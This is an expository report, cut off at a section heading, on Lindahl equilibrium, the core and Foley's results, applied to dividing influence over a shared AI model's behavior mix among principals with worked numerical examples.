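# Lindahl equilibrium and the core when an AI's behavior is a public good

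## Why the behavior of a shared AI can be a public good

Lindahl equilibrium is a way for people who must live with one common outcome to divide its cost and the say over it. The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed its basis in 1919, suggesting that each person pay a personal price for the thing they share. In 1970 Duncan Foley gave the idea its modern form and proved that the result lies in the core, the set of outcomes that no group could improve on for all its members with its own resources. Economists had services like defense and street lighting in mind. The idea is relevant to AI because a company usually trains one model, or a handful, and opens it to a very large number of people, who may disagree about how it should behave. Whether personal contributions could give those people a stable division of influence depends first on whether the model's behavior is a public good, as defense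 and street lighting are.

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves as much for everyone else and nobody can shut a particular person out of it. The light from a lighthouse is the usual example, because a second ship takes nothing from the first and the keeper cannot hide the beam from a captain who has not paid. A sandwich is a private good, because whoever eats it leaves none for others and the shop can withhold it until somebody pays. A public good need not be desirable, and people may receive one that they would pay to be rid of.

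### What the users of one AI share

Access to an AI model is not a public good. The company that runs it can close an account or charge a subscription, and every reply uses computing time that the company cannot give to another user. A reply, such as an edited letter, mostly benefits the person who asked for it.

The behavior that the company trained into the model is different. If the model declines a certain kind of request, the refusal is not used up as more users encounter it. The company also cannot exempt one user from the refusal and apply it to the next unless it builds a way to tell them apart. Part of the effect also reaches people who have no account. A model that will not help with a biological weapon protects them too, and nobody could exclude them from that protection.

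In this report, a *principal* is any person or group whose preferences the shared AI should serve. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behavior it intends for its Claude models. There, the principals are Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on its models and the end users. Anthropic wrote the document for all its mainline, general-access models. The clearest case of shared behavior is the document's short list of "hard constraints", such as never giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. Anthropic adds that some of its specialized models do not fully fit the document, so even these constraints may not be shared by all its models.

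OpenAI publishes a counterpart for its GPT models, the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which they can. When a user asks for help making a bomb, the hard safety rule should override the request. When a user asks the model to insult him for fun, the model should generally comply, because the policy against abuse has lower authority than the user's wish. Among the defaults, tone and style may change with the conversation, while truthfulness and objectivity should give way only to an explicit instruction.

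OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts line by line and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. The red lines are the same, and user-level principles can still be explicitly overridden. However, the revision changed how much of the model's behavior people share. OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance, and according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), style should now adapt to each person's preferences. This makes style less of a public good and more of a private one. Users can also now override the principle on controlling an action's side effects, which nobody could override before, although Mowshowitz passes on an assessment by Claude Opus that this changes little in practice.

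The developer partly decides which of an AI's behaviors are public and which are private. A setting that each user can change is close to a private good, because two users can choose differently at the same time. Political commentary combines both kinds. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a case from the new Spec in which a user has told ChatGPT that he is a convinced Democrat and then asks about a US Supreme Court ruling. He should still get both sides' arguments unless he has explicitly asked for a partisan reading. He can therefore choose the answer he gets, but the default and the rule against guessing at a partisan preference are the same for everybody. OpenAI also adds safeguards for users under 18, so that group shares a behavior that other users don't.

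Adding user settings can settle disputes over an AI's behavior only to the extent that people care just about their own conversations. Someone who fears that blunt advice about drug doses will hurt a stranger can't prevent this by changing her own settings, because they don't affect the stranger's conversations. How much of an AI's behavior is a public good therefore depends on what people's preferences are about, as well as on the software. It also depends on how the model actually behaves. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and users share the trained behavior, including its faults.

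### Sharing an outcome without agreeing on it

A good can be public even if the people who share it don't like it equally, or at all. One of OpenAI's arguments for publishing rules is that they help people coordinate even when they disagree. Somebody still has to choose the rules, and the usual training methods are a rather harsh way to do it.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works through the simplest case. Developers commonly train a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a program learns a score from their comparisons, and the developer trains the model to produce answers with high scores. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and slightly more than half of the people prefer the first. The trained model then gives the first answer every time, and the other group, though nearly as large, gets nothing.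 If a few people change their minds, the model switches entirely to the second answer. In practice, developers often add a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, which makes the switch less abrupt and leaves the smaller group some share of the answers. The size of that share depends on the strength of the penalty and where the model started, as well as on the size of the group.

Kim and colleagues would like the model's answers to reflect the sizes of the two groups, which is one view of fair division. To compare it with other views, we need a way to state how much each person likes an outcome, and a test for waste.

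### Utility, Pareto efficiency and Samuelson's condition

*Utility* is a number that records how much a person likes an outcome. If Ann's utility is 3 with the lamp on and 2 with it off, she prefers it on. An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no available change would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. If two children each hold the toy the other wants, the outcome is not efficient, because a swap would make both better off.

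Efficiency rules out waste, but it doesn't determine how much influence each principal should have. A model that did only what one principal likes best would be efficient, provided that any change would make that principal worse off.

For a public good, though, an efficient amount satisfies *Samuelson's condition*, which Paul Samuelson set out in 1954. At that amount, the sum of what people would give up for one more unit equals the cost of that unit. If one more street lamp costs $100 and the four households beneath it would pay $40, $30, $20 and $10 for it, the condition holds.

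A teaching note, University of Arizona's *Lindahl Equilibrium*, has a fuller case. Five homeowners on a lake, Amy, Bev, Cat, Dee and Eve, can hire a firm to spray against mosquitoes at $40 a tank. Each has the utility

u = y − ½(a − x)²

where x is the number of tanks sprayed each week, y is the money she has left for other things, and a is the number of tanks she would want if spray cost nothing: 30 for Amy, then 27, 24, 21, and 18 for Eve. From this formula, one more tank is worth a − x dollars to her. Added up over the five, it is worth 120 − 5x. Setting that equal to $40 gives x = 16, and at 16 tanks the five values are $14, $11, $8, $5 and $2, which do sum to $40.

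The values add because one tank serves all five people at once. A sandwich feeds only one person, so each buyer would compare its price with her own appetite. Sixteen tanks is efficient because another tank is worth more to the group than it costs below that amount, and less above it. At 10 tanks, the next one is worth $70 to the group and costs $40, so the five could split the bill in a way that leaves each of them better off. At 20 tanks, the last one still costs $40 but is worth only about $20 to the group, and Eve would pay to have less.

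Homeowners acting alone buy nothing, because even Amy, who values the first tank most, would pay $40 for a benefit of at most $30. A voluntary fund does no better, since each homeowner compares the full $40 with her own benefit and ignores the benefit to the other four. By the formula above, the group misses out on a net gain of $640 a week.

Splitting the bill equally doesn't bring agreement either. At $8 a tank each, Amy would ask for 22 tanks, Cat for 16 and Eve for 10, but they all live beside the same lake. Lindahl's personal prices address this disagreement.

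The lake example has one efficient amount, however money is distributed, because under its utility function an extra dollar is always worth the same. With other preferences, the efficient amount can change when money is redistributed.

### An amount to pay for, or a total to divide

The lake is an example of what may be called the *amount model*. People can spend their money on themselves or on one public good, and the question is how much of the good to buy and who pays. Several companies that rely on the same AI model and pool money for its safety testing would face this question. Each has a reason to let the others pay, because it keeps whatever it does not contribute.

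A shared AI will answer in some way or other, so people often disagree about which way it should answer and how often it should answer each way. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (Kroer and Peters, 2026) studies problems of this sort. The tradition that began with Samuelson asks how to reach the efficient amount of spending when people are tempted to free-ride, whereas Kroer and Peters take the total as given and ask how to divide it. Cities do this when residents vote on how to spend a fixed part of the budget. Kroer and Peters also mention a lecturer who lets students vote on how to distribute class time across topics, which is perhaps the everyday case closest to a shared AI.

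In this *fixed-total model* there is a total B and a list of public goods. An outcome x is a list of amounts, x₁, x₂ and so on, none of them negative, which together come to at most B. Each participant i has a budget Bᵢ, and the budgets sum to B; if everyone is to count equally, each gets the same. Participant i puts a value vᵢⱼ, zero or more, on each unit of good j. Utility is value times amount, summed over the goods:

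uᵢ(x) = vᵢ₁x₁ + vᵢ₂x₂ + …

Kroer and Peters allow caps on how much funding some goods can receive, and treat the case without caps separately.

For an AI, the goods are possible behaviors and the total is 1. The list x is then the *behavior mix*: the share of each behavior in the model's replies, in its time or in the effort that goes into training it. Bᵢ is principal i's *influence budget*, the part of the total that this principal is entitled to direct. Unlike the homeowners' money, this budget has no other use, so a principal has no reason to hold it back and rely on others' contributions, though the principal might still gain by misstating which behaviors it values. Adding a unit of one behavior requires no money, but it displaces a unit of another.

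The formula for utility is a strong simplification. It assumes that twice as much of a behavior is exactly twice as good, so it cannot represent a principal who dislikes inconsistency and would prefer either of two behaviors all the time to a blend of both. Because values cannot be negative, it also cannot represent a behavior that harms a principal. And some behaviors should not be part of a mix. Helping with a bioweapon in one conversation out of three is not a compromise between people who favor it and people who oppose it. The model suits the many choices where an AI can reasonably use more of one approach and less of another, such as how much to caveat, when to send someone to a professional, or how bluntly to give bad news.

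### Three principals and three behaviors

Suppose an AI answers health questions for three principals, each with an influence budget of 1/3. It can give three kinds of reply. *Cautious* replies keep to general information and refer the person to a doctor. *Frank* replies give the full answer without softening. *Balanced* replies answer the question and add the main warnings. Principals 1 and 2 like cautious replies best, principal 3 likes frank replies best, and all three find balanced replies fairly good.

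| | Influence budget | Cautious | Balanced | Frank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Principal 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Principal 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

Each principal's utility is the sum of value times share. If half of the replies were Cautious and half Balanced, principals 1 and 2 would each have utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and principal 3 would have 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. We can use these utilities to rank mixes for one principal, but not to compare principals. Principals 1 and 3 both assign a value of 1 to their favorite, but they may not care about it equally strongly.

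## Personal prices: what a Lindahl equilibrium is

### Lindahl's cost shares

When the five homeowners split the price of a tank equally, they cannot agree on how many tanks to buy. Lindahl's idea was to change the split until they agree. In *Just Taxation* (1958), the English translation of his 1919 text, Lindahl started with two groups of taxpayers, one relatively well-to-do and the other relatively poor, and asked how they should divide the total cost of what they use together. Roemer and Silvestre (2023), in *Kant and Lindahl*, group him with Knut Wicksell, who wrote in 1896, because both analyzed public goods through parliamentary negotiation.

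If the richer group pays 60% of the cost, the poorer group pays 40%, so the share one group agrees to cover sets the price the other faces. Lindahl drew a diagram of this, which van den Nouweland, Tijs and Wooders (2002) reproduce in *Axiomatization of ratio equilibria in public good economies*. The horizontal axis shows one group's share of the cost, and each group's curve shows how much public spending it would approve at each division of the cost. As a group's share rises it approves less, while the other group, whose share is falling, approves more. The curves cross at the only division where both groups approve the same amount.

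Takahashi's *The Core Involving Public Goods Revisited* describes how a government could find the crossing by trial. The government announces each party's share of the cost and asks how much of the public good each would like. If the answers differ, it raises the share of the party that asked for more, lowers the other's, and asks again. It stops when both ask for the same amount.

The same procedure works for the homeowners on the lake. At $8 a tank each, Amy and Bev want more than 16 tanks while Dee and Eve want fewer, so the association should raise Amy's and Bev's prices and lower Dee's and Eve's. The University of Arizona gives the prices at the end of this process. Each homeowner pays what one more tank is worth to her at 16 tanks, from $14 for Amy and $11 for Bev down to $2 for Eve. With x tanks, the next one is worth 30 − x dollars to Amy, so at a price of $14 she wants 16 tanks.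 It is worth 18 − x dollars to Eve, so at a price of $2 she also wants 16. The five prices add up to the cost of a tank. Amy pays $224 a week and Eve pays $32, and each of the five is $128 a week better off than with no spray. Their total gain is $640 a week, the amount they lose when each of them acts alone. The gains are equal because of the utility function in this example, and generally they will differ.

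Amy pays more than Eve because she minds the mosquitoes more, but differences in income can have the same effect. Hirokawa (2019), in *リンダール-比率均衡と社会的厚生*, a Japanese paper on Lindahl's idea and social welfare, gives an example of three people with identical tastes who have 27, 16 and 7 units of money. They all ask for 36 units of the public good when the richest pays half of the cost, the next a third and the poorest a sixth. In another example, where an extra unit of money is worth the same to everybody, income makes no difference, and someone who cares three times as much about the public good as another person pays three times as large a share.

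### Different prices, the same amount

Lindahl explained his idea in words and diagrams and, as Hirokawa points out, gave no mathematical definition. The definition that now usually carries his name comes from Foley (1967), *Lindahl's solution and the core of an economy with public goods*, an MIT working paper published in 1970.

In a Lindahl equilibrium, as Foley defines it, people face different prices and all want the same amount of the public good, because there is only one amount, which everyone shares. In a market for bread, everyone faces the same price and people buy different amounts. In both cases, each person buys until one more unit is worth only what it costs her, so her price equals the value she places on that unit. The price of bread adjusts until total demand matches total supply, whereas Lindahl prices adjust until everyone asks for the same amount.

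Gul and Pesendorfer (2020), in *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*, turn the second kind of market into the first by treating each person's use of a public good as a separate private good. On the lake, Amy's spray and Eve's spray would be different products that the spraying firm can only make together. Each tank would then earn the firm the sum of the five personal prices. Treating the public good this way lets Gul and Pesendorfer apply standard results about ordinary markets, including the proof that an equilibrium exists.

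### The conditions for a fixed total

Kroer and Peters write Foley's definition for the case in which the total is already fixed. In terms of an AI, one unit of any behavior uses up one unit of the principals' combined influence budgets, and pᵢⱼ is the Lindahl price that principal i faces for one unit of behavior j. A behavior mix x and a set of prices, none of them negative, form a Lindahl equilibrium if they meet these conditions:

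- Affordability: at its own prices, each principal can pay for the whole mix out of its own budget, so pᵢ₁x₁ + pᵢ₂x₂ + … is at most Bᵢ.
- Utility maximization: no other list of amounts that the principal could afford at those prices would give it more utility than x.
- Profit maximization: for each behavior, the principals' prices add up to at most 1, and to exactly 1 if the behavior appears in the mix.

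Affordability is an ordinary budget limit, except that each principal pays toward the entire mix rather than a private share of it. The agreement comes from utility maximization, because each principal could have picked x while considering only its own prices and budget. A principal may like other lists equally well, since linear utility often leaves it indifferent among several. Kroer and Peters also let a principal consider amounts that could not fit into any real mix. If a behavior's price is low enough, a principal can consider buying 1.5 units of it, even though the whole mix adds up to 1.

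The last condition gets its name from an imagined producer who takes the principals' money and can turn one unit of it into one unit of any behavior. If the prices for a behavior added up to 1.2, the producer would gain 0.2 on every unit and would want to make an unlimited amount. If the prices for a behavior in the mix added up to 0.8, the producer would lose 0.2 on every unit and would drop it. Kroer and Peters concede that this interpretation is less clear than those of the other conditions, and an AI has no such producer. The condition keeps the mix from spending any of the total on a behavior when the principals would together pay more for another. It is close to Samuelson's condition for an efficient amount of a public good.

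Multiplying each price by the amount gives the principal's *contribution* to a behavior:

bᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼxⱼ

Because the prices for any behavior in the mix add up to 1, the principals' contributions to it add up to its share, xⱼ. A principal with a price of 0.3 contributes 30% of that share. The whole mix is therefore the sum of the principals' contributions, and each principal's contributions add up to no more than its budget.

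Kroer and Peters illustrate this with "personal projects", where each person likes exactly one project and nobody else likes it. Suppose that three groups share an AI tutor, that each group understands a different language, and that their influence budgets are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Each group's price for its own language must be above zero, or it would ask for an unlimited amount. Each group therefore spends its whole budget on its own language, so its prices for the other two must be zero if it is to choose the same mix as everyone else. Each group is then the only one paying for its language, so its price for that language must be 1. The tutor spends half of its time on the first group's language and a quarter on each of the others. The same reasoning applies to two groups of nearly equal size that each value only one of two answers. Each answer appears in proportion to the budgets behind it,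 whereas the trained model described by Kim and colleagues always gave the answer preferred by the slightly larger group.

In these cases nobody pays for a behavior they do not value, but a cap can change that. In an example from Kroer and Peters, two people have budgets of 0.5 each. One likes only a project that can absorb at most 0.25, and the other likes only a project with no cap. In one equilibrium, neither pays for what they don't value, and a quarter of the total budget goes unspent. In another, the first person spends her remaining 0.25 on the uncapped project, which covers a third of its cost and raises its funding from 0.5 to 0.75. She neither gains nor loses, because she has no other use for the money.

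### Working out the prices

When utility is linear and there are no caps, the mix determines the prices. Principal i gets the most from its budget Bᵢ by spending it only on the behaviors that offer the most value per unit of price. It spends its whole budget at this best rate, rᵢ, so its utility is uᵢ = rᵢBᵢ, and therefore rᵢ = uᵢ/Bᵢ.

Now take any behavior that is in the mix and that the principal values. It must offer exactly the rate rᵢ. If it offered more, the principal would want to move its entire budget there. If it offered less, the principal would be wasting what it contributes to that behavior and would prefer a different list. So vᵢⱼ/pᵢⱼ equals uᵢ/Bᵢ, and rearranging gives

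pᵢⱼ = Bᵢ × vᵢⱼ / uᵢ

A principal's price for a behavior is their budget times the value they place on it, divided by their total utility from the mix. If a behavior is not in the mix, this formula gives the lowest price at which the principal would not want to switch to it. A higher price also works, as long as all principals' prices for that behavior add up to at most 1.

A principal with a larger budget pays higher prices and so funds more of the mix. Doubling all of a principal's values doubles both vᵢⱼ and uᵢ, so the price doesn't change and the principal gains no influence by claiming to care more about everything. It might still gain by misstating how much it likes one behavior compared with another.

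### The equilibrium for the three principals

In the health-question example, each principal could simply put its third of the influence into its favorite behavior, which gives 2/3 Cautious replies and 1/3 Frank ones. Principals 1 and 2 then have utility 2/3, and principal 3 has 1/3. By the formula, principals 1 and 2 would each pay (1/3 × 0.6)/(2/3) = 0.3 for a unit of Balanced, and principal 3 would pay (1/3 × 0.6)/(1/3) = 0.6. Together they would pay 1.2 for a unit that costs 1, so this mix is not an equilibrium and should include some Balanced replies.

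Suppose instead that the mix contains Cautious and Balanced replies but no Frank ones. Only principals 1 and 2 value Cautious, and they are identical, so each must pay 0.5 per unit for it. At that price they get a value of 2 per unit of budget, so a budget of 1/3 gives each of them a utility of 2/3. Balanced must give them the same value per unit of budget, so they each pay 0.6/2 = 0.3 for it. Principal 3 pays the remaining 0.4 of the price of Balanced, and its whole budget of 1/3 buys 5/6 of a unit. The remaining 1/6 of the mix is Cautious.

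| | Price of Cautious | Price of Balanced | Price of Frank | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Principal 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Principal 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Sum of prices | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | |
| Share of the mix | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | |

Principals 1 and 2 each contribute 0.5 × 1/6 = 1/12 to Cautious and 0.3 × 5/6 = 1/4 to Balanced, for a total of 1/3. Principal 3 contributes 0.4 × 5/6 = 1/3 to Balanced. Each principal therefore spends exactly its budget of 1/3. The contributions add up to 1/6 for Cautious and 5/6 for Balanced, which match their shares of the mix.

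Cautious and Balanced both give principals 1 and 2 a value of 2 per unit of price, and Frank is worth nothing to them, so with a budget of 1/3 each, neither can get a utility above 2/3. Principal 3 gets 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 per unit of price from Balanced and 1/(2/3) = 1.5 from Frank, so it would do no better by moving its budget to Frank, its favorite behavior. Its utility cannot exceed 1.5 × 1/3 = 1/2. For each of the two behaviors in the mix, the principals' prices add up to 1. For Frank, they add up to only 2/3, so Frank stays out of the mix.

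The AI gives no Frank replies, even though principal 3 likes them best, because nobody would help principal 3 pay for them, whereas principals 1 and 2 cover 60% of the price of Balanced. Principal 3 is still better off than under the simple division, where it chose a third of the replies and had a utility of 1/3. Principals 1 and 2 have a utility of 2/3 either way.

### Paying per unit or paying a share of the cost

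The AI example treats a price and a share of the cost as the same thing, but they can differ, and economists disagree about which of them Lindahl meant. In a *ratio equilibrium*, which Mamoru Kaneko defined in 1977, each person pays a fixed percentage of the total cost. The percentages add up to 100 and are set so that everybody wants the same amount. In Foley's version, each person pays a personal price for every unit.

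Foley's version and ratio equilibrium differ when each extra unit costs more than the last. Suppose that x tanks of spray cost x² dollars. Ten tanks then cost $100, and one more adds about $20. In Foley's version the personal prices add up to the cost of one more tank, so the homeowners would pay $20 for each of the ten tanks, or $200. The firm keeps $100 as profit, so the definition must also specify who owns the firm and receives the profit. In a ratio equilibrium the homeowners divide the actual bill of $100, and there is no profit to assign. Hirokawa regards this as an improvement on Lindahl equilibrium.

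Van den Nouweland, Tijs and Wooders argue that it is also closer to Lindahl's text, and quote his remark that "demand and supply do not concern the collective goods themselves but only shares therein". Their main argument is a proof that begins with a property called consistency. Suppose that everyone has agreed on cost shares and an amount, and then some people leave, still promising to pay their shares. If the remaining people reconsider, they should arrive at the same agreement. On the lake, Amy and Bev could leave after promising to pay their $25 of every $40 tank. Cat, Dee and Eve would then face a price of $15 a tank. When there are x tanks, one more is worth 63 − 3x dollars to the three of them together. That equals $15 at 16 tanks, the amount already agreed, so they would not change it.

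Van den Nouweland and colleagues add a converse, which requires that an agreement acceptable in this way to every smaller group is acceptable to everyone. They also require that a person on her own chooses what is best for her. They prove that the ratio equilibrium is the only solution that meets all of these requirements. This is a good argument that the ratio equilibrium captures the idea of agreeing on shares, but the proof cannot settle whether Lindahl had the same requirements in mind, which is a question about his text. In *Lindahl and Equilibrium*, van den Nouweland (2015) found a discrepancy between what Lindahl wrote in 1919 and the modern definition of Lindahl equilibrium, and called the ratio equilibrium "seemingly forgotten". Anich and Van Essen (2025) loosen the idea further in *Just Lindahl Taxation*. They give each person a personal price schedule, so that the price she pays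 can change with the amount of the public good, because ordinary Lindahl prices can lead to outcomes that seem unjust.

When cost is proportional to the amount, the ratio equilibrium and Foley's equilibrium are the same. Cost is proportional in the lake example, where every tank costs $40, and in the fixed-total model, where each unit of any behavior takes one unit of the total. Dividing influence over an AI this way therefore doesn't require deciding which of the two equilibria Lindahl meant.

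### Prices that nobody pays

Unlike the homeowners on the lake, who write checks, nobody in the fixed-total model pays anything, because influence budgets are not money. The prices are a step in a calculation. A developer who knew each principal's budget and values could compute the mix and the prices together without showing anyone a price. What users pay for access to the AI need not affect their influence budgets.

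Gul and Pesendorfer describe the same idea for an organization that must choose among several alternatives when its members cannot pay each other. Every member gets an equal budget of fiat money, tokens that can be used only for this decision, and faces a personal price for each alternative. Members choose lotteries, such as a 50% chance of one alternative and a 50% chance of another. In their example, half of a town's inhabitants want project A and half want project B. Each person gets one token and faces a price of 2 for the project they support and 0 for the other. A token buys a 50% chance of the favored project, so both sides choose a coin toss between the two. Replacing the chances with shares of an AI's replies gives the fixed-total model.

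Unlike Kroer and Peters's definition, Gul and Pesendorfer's does not let anyone consider buying lotteries whose chances add up to more than 1. In the health example, the mix of 1/6 Cautious and 5/6 Balanced is still an equilibrium under this rule, but so is a mix of 4/9 Cautious and 5/9 Balanced. With the second mix, principals 1 and 2 each pay 0.5 for Cautious and 0.2 for Balanced, while principal 3 pays 0.6 for Balanced and would pay 1 for Frank. Principals 1 and 2 each get a utility of 7/9, and principal 3 gets only 1/3.

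Kroer and Peters's definition excludes this second mix. At a price of 0.2, principal 1 could spend its budget of 1/3 on 5/3 units of Balanced, which it would value at 1, more than the 7/9 it gets from the mix. But no mix can contain 5/3 units of a behavior, since its shares add up to 1, so it is fair to question whether this option should count. If it does not, every mix with between 1/6 and 4/9 Cautious replies and the rest Balanced is an equilibrium, and the personal prices no longer determine how much influence principal 3 has.

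## The core, and Foley's proof that Lindahl outcomes belong to it

That range, from 1/6 to 4/9 Cautious replies with the rest Balanced, is also the core of the health example. For any mix in this range, no group of principals could make all its members better off by spending its own influence budgets separately. The mix that satisfies Kroer and Peters's definition is at one end of the range.

### What counts as an objection

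A *coalition* is any group of principals, from a single one to all of them. It has an *objection* to a mix x if it can find another list of amounts, z, that its members prefer and can pay for. If Bₛ stands for the members' influence budgets added together, they can pay for z when

z₁ + z₂ + … ≤ Bₛ

If some behaviors have caps, z must respect those too. A coalition with an objection to x *blocks* x.

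Kroer and Peters define two cores, because members can prefer z in a stronger or a weaker sense. A mix is in the *weak core* if no coalition has an objection that makes every one of its members strictly better off. It is in the *core* if no coalition has an objection that makes at least one member better off and no member worse off. The core allows more objections, so every mix in it is also in the weak core. Many authors call the weak core simply "the core". For example, Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016), in *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem*, study residents who vote on how to spend public money, and their "core" rules out only objections that every member strictly prefers.

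In their setting, a tenth of the residents can object with any plan that costs a tenth of the money. Similarly, a principal with a third of the influence over an AI can propose 1/3 Frank replies and nothing else, then compare the value of that third with the value of the whole existing mix. The AI would still give the other two-thirds of its replies in some way, but the definition doesn't count them.

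### The core of the health example

Majority voting would choose Cautious replies alone, because principals 1 and 2 rank them first. A rule that picks the highest total utility would also choose them, because the totals are 2 for Cautious, 1.8 for Balanced and 1 for Frank. But an AI that is always cautious gives principal 3 a utility of 0. Principal 3 could get a utility of 1/3 by spending its own budget of 1/3 on Frank, so it blocks this outcome by itself.

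Giving only Balanced replies yields 0.6 for every principal, and no mix gives the worst-off principal more. Principals 1 and 2 block it because they can put their combined 2/3 of the influence on Cautious and get 2/3 each.

Fain and colleagues give a starker example of the core conflicting with helping the worst-off. All voters but one like the first of two projects, and the remaining voter likes the second. Making the worst-off voter as well off as possible requires splitting the city's money equally between the projects. With 100 voters, one person then directs as much money as the other 99 combined, whereas the core gives the second project 1%.

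The core also excludes the simple division into 2/3 Cautious and 1/3 Frank replies, because all three principals together would object to it. With 1/3 Cautious and 2/3 Balanced replies, principals 1 and 2 would rise from 0.67 to 0.73, and principal 3 from 0.33 to 0.4.

We can find the whole core by first ruling out mixes with this kind of waste. If a mix contains both Cautious and Frank replies, we can move 0.1 from each to Balanced, and every principal loses 0.1 and gains 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. (If there is less than 0.1 of either, moving a smaller equal amount from each also works.) So no mix in the core contains both. A mix in the core must also use the whole total, since more Balanced replies would help everyone.

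That leaves mixes of Balanced with Frank and mixes of Balanced with Cautious. The first kind gives principals 1 and 2 at most 0.6, and they can get 2/3 on their own. So the core can contain only mixes of Cautious and Balanced. If c is the share of Cautious, then

u₁ = u₂ = c + 0.6(1 − c) = 0.6 + 0.4c

u₃ = 0.6(1 − c)

Principals 1 and 2 have an objection if c is below 1/6, because 0.6 + 0.4c is then less than 2/3. Principal 3 has an objection if c is above 4/9, because 0.6(1 − c) is then less than 1/3.

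The remaining coalitions have no objection to any mix between these limits. Principals 1 and 3 together have a budget of 2/3, which can never give principal 1 more than the 2/3 it already has. Matching that would require spending everything on Cautious, which would leave principal 3 with nothing. The same holds for principals 2 and 3. For all three together, consider the sum of 0.6 times principal 1's utility and 0.4 times principal 3's. A unit of Cautious or Balanced adds 0.6 to this sum and a unit of Frank adds 0.4, so no mix can score above 0.6. Every mix in the range scores exactly 0.6, so no change can help one of these two principals without hurting the other, because that would raise the sum.

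| Mix | Utility of principals 1 and 2 | Utility of principal 3 | Who objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious only | 1 | 0 | Principal 3 |
| Balanced only | 0.6 | 0.6 | Principals 1 and 2 |
| 2/3 Cautious, 1/3 Frank | 2/3 | 1/3 | All three together |
| 4/9 Cautious, 5/9 Balanced | 7/9 | 1/3 | Nobody |
| 1/6 Cautious, 5/6 Balanced (Lindahl) | 2/3 | 1/2 | Nobody |

The Lindahl mix is at the end of the range that is best for principal 3. Principals 1 and 2 get exactly what they could get without principal 3, so principal 3 gets the whole gain from sharing one mix. At the other end, principal 3 gets only what it could get alone.

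Fain and colleagues note that the core stays the same if we rescale anyone's utility without changing how that person ranks the outcomes, so it does not depend on how strongly one principal feels compared with another. The total-utility rule's choice can change under such rescaling. If we multiplied all of principal 3's values by 4, the totals would be 2 for Cautious, 3.6 for Balanced and 4 for Frank, and the rule would switch from Cautious to Frank. Each principal would still rank the mixes as before, so the core would still run from 1/6 to 4/9.

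### Foley's market with a separate product for each person

Foley published *Resource Allocation and the Public Sector* in the same year as his working paper on Lindahl's solution, and it has a less demanding idea of equilibrium. Somebody proposes an amount of each public good together with the taxes to pay for it, and the proposal stands unless there is a change that all consumers and producers favor. Hammond and Villar (1998), who compare the two kinds of equilibrium in *Efficiency with Non-Convexities*, call this a negative consensus. A Lindahl equilibrium is a positive consensus, because everyone agrees that the same outcome is best at the prices they face.

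The negative consensus is much weaker than the core, as the lake example shows. Suppose the five homeowners buy 16 tanks and Amy pays the entire $640 bill. The negative consensus allows this proposal, because 16 tanks is the efficient amount and any change that helps Amy must make a neighbor worse off. But the spray is worth only $352 to Amy, so she would rather have none and pay nothing. She therefore has an objection by herself, and the proposal is outside the core.

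At Lindahl prices, no group of homeowners on the lake has an objection. A group of k homeowners that buys spray for itself can gain at most (A − 40)²/2k dollars a week, where A is the sum of the number of tanks each member would want if spray were free. All five together gain 80²/10 = $640, which matches the earlier figure. Amy, Bev, Cat and Dee could gain 62²/8 = $480.50 without Eve, but they gain 4 × $128 = $512 at Lindahl prices. Smaller groups fall further short of what they gain at Lindahl prices.

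Foley had to show both that such prices always exist and that they lead to outcomes in the core. To prove existence, he translated the public goods into private goods, as Gul and Pesendorfer also do. Florenzano and del Mercato (2006) set out the construction in detail in *Edgeworth and Lindahl-Foley equilibria of a general equilibrium model*. In the health example, it works as follows.

Each behavior becomes three products, one for each principal, so there are nine in all. The producer makes the three versions of a behavior together. Only principal 1 wants Cautious-for-1, so its market price is in effect a personal price for principal 1. The nine market prices are the Lindahl prices already found for the example.

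The proof must still return to the original problem, in which everyone must receive the same amount. In the enlarged market, the producer may deliver less of a product than it could, so one principal might receive 0.4 of a behavior and another 0.5. Florenzano and del Mercato show that the same resources can then provide everyone with a single amount at least as large as anybody received. Nobody loses by moving to that amount, provided that nobody dislikes having more. Their proofs rely heavily on this assumption, which they call "no public bads".

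The same translation works beyond public goods. Bergstrom and Rader (1978), in *An Economic Approach to Social Choice II*, pair a game or a society with an equivalent economy, so that a Lindahl equilibrium of the game or society corresponds to a competitive equilibrium of the economy. Results about the existence and efficiency of competitive equilibrium then apply to these Lindahl equilibria too.

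Foley's existence proof uses a fixed-point theorem. Under suitable conditions, such a theorem guarantees that a rule for revising something, such as a list of prices, leaves at least one list unchanged. That list is an equilibrium, but the theorem gives no method for finding it. Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2006), in *Existence, Uniqueness and Some Comparative Statics for Ratio- and Lindahl Equilibria*, point out that proofs of this kind are mathematically demanding, and give an elementary one for a single public good. For any amount of the good, they find the price at which each person would ask for exactly that amount, and add up the prices. The sum falls as the amount rises, so it can equal the cost only once. In the lake example, this happens at 16 tanks. This method does not work for several behaviors, because there is no single amount to vary.

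Foley's existence theorem also assumes that everyone strictly prefers more of every good. In the fixed-total model, this means all values must be above zero, as Kroer and Peters observe. The health example has three zeros, so the theorem does not cover it, although the prices found earlier show it has an equilibrium. Kroer and Peters prove existence for the general case with zeros and caps.

### The proof that no coalition can object

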